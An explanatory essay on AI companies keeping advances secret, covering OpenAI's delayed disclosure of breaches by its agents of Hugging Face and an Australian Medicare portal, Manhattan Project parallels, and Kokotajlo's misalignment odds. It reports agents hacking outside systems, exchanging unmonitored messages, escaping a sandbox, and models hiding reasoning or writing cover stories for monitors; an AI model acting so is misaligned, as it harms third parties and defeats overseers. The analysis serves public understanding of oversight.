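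Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. A governance expert hired by Musk's side testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Molo's account was true. According to a news story reposted by Sarkariforms, McCauley similarly said that Altman wrongly cited advice from OpenAI's legal department before a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. The repost is a weak source, and it may have confused GPT-4 Turbo with the model Microsoft tested in 2022.

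Altman disputes that he is dishonest. When Molo asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's main answer to its former directors is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board oversaw. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and kept the full report private. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down and that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that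 the directors had not dismissed him over product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

The summary does not settle whether the board had received accurate information about safety approvals, because directors could have dismissed Altman for other reasons and still have been misinformed about safety. Toner and McCauley are not neutral, since both left the board after losing the fight over Altman. But McCauley gave her account under oath, and Microsoft confirmed that the India test had skipped the approval. So there is fairly good evidence that the directors learned of some things late. The evidence that Altman deceived them on purpose is weaker, because it comes mostly from people who had fallen out with him.

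### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's executives could not have told anyone promptly about the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, because they did not know their own models were responsible. But some of their staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists what employees noticed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, and hacking tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

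Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, and the investigation found Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July, the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

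OpenAI took nine days from 11 July to discover its role. It told Hugging Face that same day and the public a day later, so almost all of the delay was due to OpenAI not noticing its involvement. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The late May sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, and the first alarm came two weeks before it, so employees knew enough to raise questions while there was still time to prevent the break-in.

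Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. Employees also said that Brockman and the head of security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. It is unclear whether the board's Safety and Security Committee heard of these warnings before July. After the breach, OpenAI said it was briefing the committee regularly.

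OpenAI never intended to release the model that mainly drove the attack. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that only a few of its staff used it, for internal research. Outside investigators came in only after the breach. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period began on the day the hacking tests resumed and left out the earlier warnings, although OpenAI described those in its own report.

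### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI found its next major incident by searching records of past training and testing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Its dates are in Australian time, which is ahead of US time.

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach in New York on 23 September.

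| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the breach | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers its model's role | 20 July (9 days after the start) | By 12 August (at most 54 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July (10 days) | 23 September in New York (97 days) |
| Time from discovery to telling the victim | Less than a day | At least 29 days |

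OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government. The delay may have been longer, because TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives mid-August as OpenAI's own date for the discovery but says elsewhere that the company knew in July.

OpenAI had a good opportunity to disclose the breach during that time, when Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a Guardian Australia report. Altman may not have known about it. But on 28 July, in an update on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had publicly promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly.

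Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that he also said staff had seen the matter as technical and so had looked for technical contacts. Both reasons are plausible, and neither implies an attempt to hide the breach. But a company that waits for all the facts leaves the victim exposed in the meantime, and Kwon said OpenAI had learned to report even partial information. It told the government of New South Wales about a more recent breach within 48 hours.

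Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. A company that looks hard for its own mistakes will have more to report, so a long list of disclosures can be a sign of better monitoring as well as worse behaviour.

The Australian government was slow to pass on the news too. Services Australia's security team did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and took another four days to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had formally told the government, but the people who could question the company about its models did not know until then.

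In another case, a regulator may have known before the public did. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after the Reuters story, and then said its practices for disclosing misalignment needed to expand. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

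### The Manhattan Project

In his essay for AI Futures, Kokotajlo compares a secret AGI project to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. He claims that its leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He concludes that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

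General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, divided it into compartments. His rule was that each person should know everything needed for his own job and nothing else. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them learned what they had been making when the news of Hiroshima broke on 6 August 1945. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and turned knobs for months without knowing that their machines were separating uranium.

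This secrecy also created a danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a colleague, Emilio Segrè, visited the Oak Ridge plant and found workers storing uranium solutions in a way that risked starting a nuclear chain reaction. The staff did not know that a chain reaction needs less uranium when water is present. The army did not let scientists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, explain the problem until they insisted that the plant could not operate safely otherwise.

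At first the army paid for the atomic bomb project from general funds, so members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Eventually the sums grew too large to hide this way. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb in February 1944 and four senators in June. Five members of the House committee that approves spending visited Oak Ridge in May 1945. That makes about 12 of the 531 members of Congress, or just over 2%.

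Officials worried about Congress, as Kokotajlo says. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office coordinating the war economy, warned Roosevelt that the Manhattan Project's cost was approaching $2 billion and that it would face relentless investigation if it failed. But the main reason for secrecy was the war, and the congressional leaders who were told about the project supported it and got the money approved without a public debate.

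Even high officials were not always told, as Harry Truman's case shows. As a senator in 1943, he led a committee on waste in war production and asked about a huge plant in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman then served as vice president for 82 days without learning about the atomic bomb. Stimson mentioned a powerful new explosive to him on 12 April 1945, the day Roosevelt died, and gave him a full briefing on 25 April with General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. The bombing of Hiroshima came 103 days after that briefing.

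Soviet intelligence had at least two physicists inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs had been passing on information since he worked in the British atomic programme, and in 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who began spying at 19, independently gave the Soviets information about the same design. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project.

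Kokotajlo's comparison therefore holds for Congress as a whole. Stalin's government had technical details that none of the briefed legislators had, while roughly 98% of Congress did not know the project existed. It is less clear how much Stalin himself understood, because his intelligence chief suspected that some of the reports were disinformation, and the Soviet programme stayed small until after Hiroshima. Kokotajlo also leaves out that the secrecy worked much better against Germany and Japan, the countries the United States was fighting. This one project shows that secrecy can leave overseers knowing less than a spy, but not that it usually does.

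### Decisions inside the secret

A few physicists had to decide whether the first atomic bomb test could destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found that the air would lose energy too quickly for this to happen.

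Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They compared the energy lost as radiation with the energy gained from fusion, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen reacts. Losses were at least about 1.6 times gains at every temperature, and the ratio fell that low only at temperatures far above those any bomb of the time could produce in a large enough volume of air. They still called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

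The physicists were right, but a small group of experts can miss something important. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout harmed islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Kokotajlo expects people in a secret AGI project to have similar arguments "with fewer calculations and more speculation". The physicists could compare two quantities using laws they understood fairly well. Nobody has a comparable formula for determining whether a trained model is pursuing its developers' aims, so the case for letting more people check the reasoning is stronger.

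Scientists also disagreed about using the bomb. A committee in Chicago under James Franck proposed in June 1945 that the United States first demonstrate it to other countries in an uninhabited place. A panel of four leading physicists advising the government reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. The largest group, 46%, preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

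On 17 July Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and to weigh his moral responsibilities even then. They sent it through official channels, so it had to pass through Groves, who ran the project. He held it until 1 August, when Truman was away at the Potsdam conference. Truman apparently never saw it, and decided without hearing that many of the people who built the bomb objected. The petition probably would not have changed his mind, since his advisers had already considered and rejected a demonstration.

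### Where the wartime comparison fails

The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme headed by an elected president. Roosevelt approved it, and Truman could have stopped it once he knew. Groves could claim that he withheld information from Congress on behalf of someone voters had elected. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have no such mandate, and Australian voters had no say over a company whose model entered their government's systems.

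In other ways, companies find it harder to keep secrets than the army did. An engineer who talked about the bomb in 1944 risked prison, while AI researchers can leave for a competitor, and some have spoken to reporters or testified in court. Unlike the army, which had public money and no product to sell, companies also need to attract customers and investors, which gives them a reason to announce what their models can do.

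The war gave Groves a reason for secrecy that companies lack in peacetime, although they too fear foreign spies. But the project outlasted its original purpose. By late 1944 American investigators had found evidence that Germany was far from having a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after learning this, but most of his colleagues kept working. AI companies can follow their rivals' released models closely, but they can misjudge how far ahead the unreleased ones are, and a race can continue because of that mistake.

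Unlike a bomb in storage, an AI model does work every day during training and testing, and in 2026 some of that work reached other people's computers before anyone had decided to deploy the model. Outsiders therefore sometimes have a chance to discover what a secret model can do. Hugging Face detected the intruders on its own within days, but Services Australia had noticed nothing when OpenAI emailed it 83 days later.

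## Why would a company keep an advance secret, and could it?

OpenAI's delays over Hugging Face and Medicare seem to have come mostly from slow detection and poor handling. But in his essay for AI Futures, Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to keep it secret for longer than companies usually do now, even while they use the system to automate their own research. He thinks they will fear a public backlash, general chaos, competitors who race harder to catch up, and a government that might shut them down.

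Such fears can explain why executives keep a secret without giving anyone else a reason to accept it. A motive justifies secrecy only if it involves a benefit to people outside the company that a narrower secret would not provide just as well.

### Theft, profit, alarm and regulation

The best justification for secrecy is preventing theft and misuse, at least when the secret is a model's weights or the methods behind it. A hostile state that stole a model able to automate AI research could quickly catch up with the company that built it. Criminals who stole a model good at hacking could use it immediately.

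It is harder to justify hiding what the model can do. Silence gives thieves less reason to steal the model, but it also leaves the people who would have to defend against such a model unprepared. Kokotajlo thinks publishing capabilities would do less harm than executives and officials will claim, because China's government will probably learn of them anyway through spying and hacking. This argument is weaker for criminal gangs, which have fewer resources than a state. Staying silent for a few weeks while software makers fix their flaws can protect the public from criminals, but that justifies a delay, not indefinite secrecy.

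Wanting to keep a commercial lead is also defensible. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts an old argument from economics that companies have less reason to pay for research if competitors can copy the results for free. This argument supports keeping methods secret, but it does little to support hiding a dangerous ability, since a rival cannot copy a model just by knowing that it can break into a web browser.

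Bostrom also notes that an inventor can profit from knowing something before others do, for example by trading on the knowledge that a market-moving technology has become feasible. That gives a company a reason to stay silent, but any profit comes partly at the expense of people who trade without that knowledge.

Fear of public alarm is a more debatable reason for secrecy. Bostrom describes the worry that a wide public debate about advanced AI would generate "more heat than light", as some people think happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Others reply that the issues are too important to leave to programmers, executives and government insiders.

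The response to Mills's Axios article of 24 November 2026 about unreleased models suggests what companies have to fear. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* collected reactions from Democratic politicians and activists. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted the public to hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. One activist wanted the companies to "pull the plug". Anthropic's shares also fell below their listing price for the first time that morning, although nothing shows that the article caused the fall.

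Apart from the call to pull the plug, this was ordinary political pressure. Companies have an interest in avoiding it, but if they succeeded, the public would lose one of its few ways to influence what happens to an unreleased model.

Executives also have reason to think that disclosure invites government control. Bostrom argued that openness about capabilities could make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see when and where to intervene. Openness about code and science might make it less likely by spreading AI development among more organisations and countries. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos in April 2026 pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

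Escaping regulation is a poor justification for secrecy because it lets the company decide whether it should be regulated. A possible exception is when a government seems likely to use the model to seize or entrench power. The company could then reasonably refuse to hand over the weights. But executives who secretly controlled such a model would have a similar opportunity to do the same, and Kokotajlo expects that even well-meaning people would be tempted.

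Anthropic and OpenAI did not act in 2026 as if their main aim were to avoid the government. Both briefed officials before releasing or announcing some of their strongest models. Axios reports that in June Anthropic also became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

### Would openness make rivals race harder?

The remaining motive is the fear of spurring rivals on, and Bostrom's paper makes the older case for it. When he wrote it, researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly published their latest work. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms.

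He argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data. More developers are then close to the front, and the leader can't slow down without risking its lead. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be ahead, but one with a month's lead may lose to a less careful competitor. The same problem arises if safety measures make the system run much more slowly.

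Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each developer near the front has a 10% chance of being willing to do so, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. With ten, it is 65%.

This is a good argument for not publishing methods and code, but Bostrom was much less sure about capabilities. He thought openness about them would help society oversee AI and adapt to it, but might also make the race worse. He welcomed openness about safety techniques, goals and governance. One reason he gave for letting outsiders examine safety in particular is that developers get less objective feedback on whether a system is safe than on what it can do, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. So even the older case for secrecy would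 not justify hiding everything about an advanced model.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would lead to an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. In his AI Futures essay, he says he now thinks this race is largely happening anyway. He expects rivals to go about as fast as they can whether or not a company announces its progress, and the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. If he is right, secrecy does little to slow anybody down, and a serious slowdown would need an international agreement.

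He also used to think that the best protection against bad people using AGI to seize power was for good people to build it first. He now says he did not take concentration of power seriously enough, and that openness could help prevent it.

His change of view on the race depends on whether announcements affect how hard rivals work. The petition "Pacing the Frontier", which Axios says more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed, supports him. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although each would prefer that both slowed down. If that comparison is exact, news of a competitor's progress changes nobody's decision, and a company gains nothing by keeping its progress secret.

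A counterexample comes from December 2022, when Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI's success seems to have pushed Google to move faster. But by 2026 the companies had far less room to speed up, and Google was reacting to a popular product, which may have a stronger effect on rivals than a published test score.

OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures in November 2026, which is some evidence that a leading company no longer treats this worry as decisive. Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Such an agreement can work only if each company knows roughly how far the others have got. Secrecy about capabilities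 could therefore prevent a joint pause that would give everyone time for the safety work Bostrom had in mind.

The disclosure may have harmed OpenAI less than it appears. According to Hindustan Times, the company measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, so a rival can't directly compare its results. Pachocki lists this as a difficulty with the measure. He also hopes to persuade the rest of the industry to accept limits, which gives OpenAI a reason to disclose first that it would not have for every advance.

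### The debate about internal use only

People in the debate Mills described cite safety as the reason to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Her sources said that rapid advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had made the newest models difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They said some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders believed researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

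One proposal would give outsiders some of the benefits through specialised products for business, science or mathematics, without access to the models' full capabilities. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that testing and using these systems internally is also risky.

Anthropic's reply was similar to that warning. Its spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company's responsibility "starts in training", and that it might hold back even when doing so was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In their published replies, neither company denied having stronger unreleased models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and IBTimes UK notes that the article includes no response from executives to that fear.

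Mills relies on more than two dozen sources, but she names none of them and does not say how many supported each claim. She gives no test scores, model names or figures for how often the models hid their reasoning. The headline's phrase "too powerful to ever release" goes further than the text, in which some of the insiders think the problem can be fixed. The article is therefore good evidence that employees are worried and that the debate is real, but not good evidence of how dangerous the models are.

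A company can reserve a model for internal use without keeping it secret. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale but still published a long account of its abilities and failures. However, a company that no longer plans to sell its best models has less commercial reason to describe them. If it also began to rely on those models for its research, outsiders might not notice how quickly it was advancing.

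### How a company could hide an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research. One may be easier to hide if AI systems do most of the work, because fewer people would need to know about it. People who think nobody could hide one usually assume that such a large project would need hundreds or thousands of people, and that somebody would talk.

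A government that wants its human researchers to keep absolute secrecy might confine them for years, question them regularly, record their conversations and mislead them about the purpose of their work. These measures are cruel and expensive, and they make people less productive. A company can do the equivalent cheaply with AI workers by running them on machines they have no permission to leave, recording everything they write and erasing what they remember. A few senior scientists might then direct thousands of AI workers.

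The company would also need to avoid attracting attention as it replaced people. It could move employees to less sensitive projects, or say that departures were part of an effort to build a smaller, more talented team. It could use AI to monitor internal computers and to keep likely whistleblowers away from the most important work.

Silos usually slow an organisation down because employees lack information that would help them. An AI assistant with wide access could reduce the slowdown by giving employees only the facts they need for a particular task. Staff would stay productive without learning how quickly the whole project was moving.

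A secret is much harder to keep when many people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any given month, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance that the secret lasts six months is 0.999^6,000, or about 0.2%. If 50 people know, it is 0.999^300, or about 74%. But people might be much more willing to talk about something as important as an intelligence explosion. If the monthly chance rises to 1%, a team of 50 has only about a 5% chance of keeping the secret for six months.

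Money is a less serious obstacle than it seems. The company could keep selling weaker models, or let industries that pay extremely well for intellectual work, such as finance, have limited access to its stronger ones. If the project cost tens of billions of dollars, private investors might cover it, as they have for some very large energy and telecommunications projects. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round in 2025. Investors would still need some reason to believe the company had made great progress.

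### Customers, data centres, spies and staff

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can raise money without selling its best models, as long as investors know they exist. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its strongest models were unreleased, but it had already described Mythos Preview in detail and announced an unreleased model's progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

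A company may also give up some secrecy to impress customers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that in March 2026 Anthropic was planning a retreat in the English countryside where the heads of large European companies would try out unreleased Claude capabilities. A company that needed complete secrecy would have to give up such events. It would also find hiring harder because, as Bostrom points out, talented researchers like to publish their work and build a reputation. The company would have less need to hire researchers if AI systems did most of the research, and less need to impress customers if weaker models brought in enough revenue.

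Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the pictures do not show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running thousands of AI researchers. Outsiders could try to calculate whether a company had more computing power than its public models needed, but they would have to know how many questions customers asked and how much computing each answer used. Watching for new construction might not help either, because most of it would come before an intelligence explosion that lasted only a few months.

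Data centres are an even poorer guide if progress comes from using computers more efficiently. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator at METR, who posts under the name Tenobrus, as saying that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A company that improved its algorithms could advance quickly without building new data centres.

Foreign spies would probably learn of an intelligence explosion, but they would have little reason to tell the public. Spying therefore weakens the argument that secrecy holds back rival countries, but the company could still hide the project from voters and most of their representatives.

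Employees are more likely to alert the public, though they might have trouble convincing people. AI companies and their critics make so many dramatic claims that people could dismiss one more as hype. A whistleblower would be more believable with examples of the model's work, records of its research or internal emails, but a company's security controls are designed to protect these. Claims that a model has already done harm are easier to believe. For instance, employees' warnings about security at OpenAI became public, with supporting emails, only after the attack on Hugging Face.

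The politicians who reacted to Mills's article took it seriously even though it contained no such documents. This suggests insiders can make themselves heard if enough of them speak, at least after a year of widely reported AI incidents. Casar wanted Democrats to make oversight of AI companies a priority, and Schatz objected to any delay, but neither could learn from the article how dangerous the models were.

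The weakest part of the argument for a secret intelligence explosion may be the assumption that AI workers keep secrets. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model posted test results on GitHub despite being told to keep them private, and an early version of Mythos Preview published details of how it had escaped from a sealed-off computer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios. OpenAI had also failed for weeks to understand the messages its agents were exchanging, so it was watching its AI workers much less closely than it could have.

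AI models could still become more discreet despite these incidents. A company might train its models to follow instructions more reliably, or cut them off from the internet. Kokotajlo notes that developers will also have to decide whether an AI should alert the government or the public when the company's own leaders have become corrupt. People planning to keep a secret would probably not train it to do so. They would then depend on the training having worked, both to keep the secret and to trust the AI with the research.

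### What became public, and what stayed hidden

Anthropic lost control of the Mythos announcement by accident, not because of a spy or a disloyal employee. Nolan reports that its blog software made uploaded files public unless somebody changed a setting, and that close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible. Two cybersecurity researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found material there. Anthropic closed public access after Fortune alerted it on 26 March, and blamed "human error".

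The files included a draft announcement in which Anthropic wrote that the model's training was complete and that it scored dramatically higher than Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also set out the plan to give defenders early access. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the post, identical except that one called the model "Mythos" and the other "Capybara".

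The leak came 30 days after wide internal use of the model began and 12 days before Anthropic published the model's system card. It shows how easily a company can reveal something by accident. Five days after the leak, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its coding tool Claude Code too, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026).

The Mythos leak is a poor test of whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion. Anthropic planned to announce the model and had written the leaked draft blog post for the public, so it had little reason to guard the draft as closely as the model's weights. A company trying to hide a model would not prepare such a post. The Claude Code leak is more worrying for a company with secrets, because Anthropic had not meant to publish that code.

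An older case at OpenAI suggests that a company can keep a more important advance fairly quiet. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 a research project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could train reasoning models on a large scale. The results were early research rather than a finished model, but he and a colleague spent that night at the office wondering how to alert people to what this meant. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until more than a year later. In the meantime, the public had little more to go on than press reports about Q*, which may or may not have been part of the same work.

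The table compares what outsiders learned in four cases before the company published a fuller account, or by the end of November 2026 if it had not published one.

| Advance | How news came out | What outsiders knew of its existence | What they knew of its capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first reasoning-model results, 2023 | Press reports about Q*, if it was the same work | A rumoured discovery | It could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems |
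| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | A mistake with blog software | The model's name, and that its training was complete | General claims about test scores and a lead in hacking |
| Unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | The attack itself; OpenAI then found that its models were responsible | Nothing until OpenAI disclosed its role | Somebody had broken into a real company's systems |
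| Models in Mills's article, November 2026 | More than two dozen sources | Both companies had stronger unreleased models | They were "far more powerful", with no measurements |

Outsiders can often guess that a stronger model exists, because frontier companies are nearly always working on one. A one-sentence leak may confirm this and even reveal a particular ability. But outsiders would need test results or access to the model to establish how strong the ability is and how reliably the model can use it. A company is therefore unlikely to hide the existence of a much stronger model for long, but it could plausibly hide the extent of the model's capabilities for months.

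AI's contribution to a company's own research may be the easiest thing to hide, since customers never see it. In OpenAI's graph of log-perplexity, progress speeds up sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. He thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Outsiders could see the acceleration in this measure only because OpenAI published the graph, and they have no independent way to check how much of it came from AI.

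## What could go wrong when very few people decide?

If a company hides how capable its models are, the few people who know will also decide what to do with them. In his AI Futures essay, Kokotajlo argues that this could easily end badly even if those people mean well. They may trust a powerful system that is misaligned, or the system may obey them and give them more power than any small group has had before.

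He was still making the broader case in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task) is probably only a few years away and that no default path to it is safe. Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that his organisation wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

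### Kokotajlo's premises

Kokotajlo starts from his forecast that a company will build AGI and hide it for some months while using it to build stronger systems. Delays of six weeks to seven months have occurred with weaker models, so the forecast is plausible, but it remains untested for AGI.

He next assumes that few people will check the system and few will judge the results. That fits how Mythos Preview was judged, since a single officer made the final assessment of its risks. It fits less well with how the model was checked, because it was widely used inside Anthropic within a day and outsiders also tested it.

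His third premise is that developers can neither predict nor measure what goals a model acquires in training. He compares them with SpaceX's engineers, who simulate each Starship launch using well-understood physics and decades of measurements, and still see rockets blow up. No comparable laws connect a neural network's training to the goals it ends up with, and interpretability is too immature to identify those goals afterwards. This premise has the best support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki's statement carries some weight because it includes his own company.

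Finally, Kokotajlo distinguishes between alignment failures that stay visible and those that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Developers can patch visible failures, but a single concealed one could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than its overseers and has broad access to the company's computers. He expects at least a few concealed failures if development is hurried and largely automated, since every new system is another chance for one. If each new system had a 5% chance of such a failure, a company that replaced its main system every month would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of at least one in a year.

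The evidence for concealment is mixed. Stix and colleagues, who define "scheming" as an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, noted in 2025 that researchers had seen incompetent forms of it in controlled tests. Mills's sources later described unreleased models that hid their reasoning. But people can only report the attempts they catch, and skilled concealment would leave little evidence, so this premise is hard to confirm or refute.

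In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models stop writing out their intermediate steps in English and instead pass themselves long lists of numbers, which people can't readily interpret. Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that if the first systems to automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be considerably better.

### Guesses at the odds

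Kokotajlo gives rough numerical estimates of how a secret project would turn out. He describes five types of misalignment and a fully aligned outcome, but his estimates run from Type 0 to Type 6.

| Label | Kokotajlo's description | His guess |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | None | 35% |
| Type 1 | The system lacks some of the intended goals and has others that nobody intended | 15% |
| Type 2 | It has the intended goals, but a likely change in circumstances would break them | 15% |
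| Type 3 | Its concepts differ from its creators' in a way that later matters a great deal | 5% |
| Type 4 | Its goals are exactly as intended but have catastrophic effects that nobody foresaw | 5% |
| Type 5 | It works exactly as its creators wished and reflects their vices, such as selfishness or recklessness | 5% |
| Type 6 | None | 15% |
| Fully aligned | It avoids all these failures | None |

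The guesses add up to 95%, and two of the labels have no description. His total for misalignment is 80% if Type 6 stands for full alignment, and 60% if Type 0 does. Both readings fit his statement that the most powerful AIs would most likely be misaligned without the people in charge realising it. He does not derive the numbers from anything and offers them only as what he would say if forced to guess, so they indicate little beyond how pessimistic he is.

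### How a small group can convince itself

People who have approved a safety technique have a motive to believe that it worked. Kokotajlo imagines them discussing a redesign that would probably let them monitor a system's high-level thoughts. The redesign would take a lot of time and money, the resulting system would be less powerful, and they aren't sure the redesign would work. They also tell themselves that the system probably isn't thinking anything terrible. The first three objections may be sound, but the last assumes what the redesign was meant to check.

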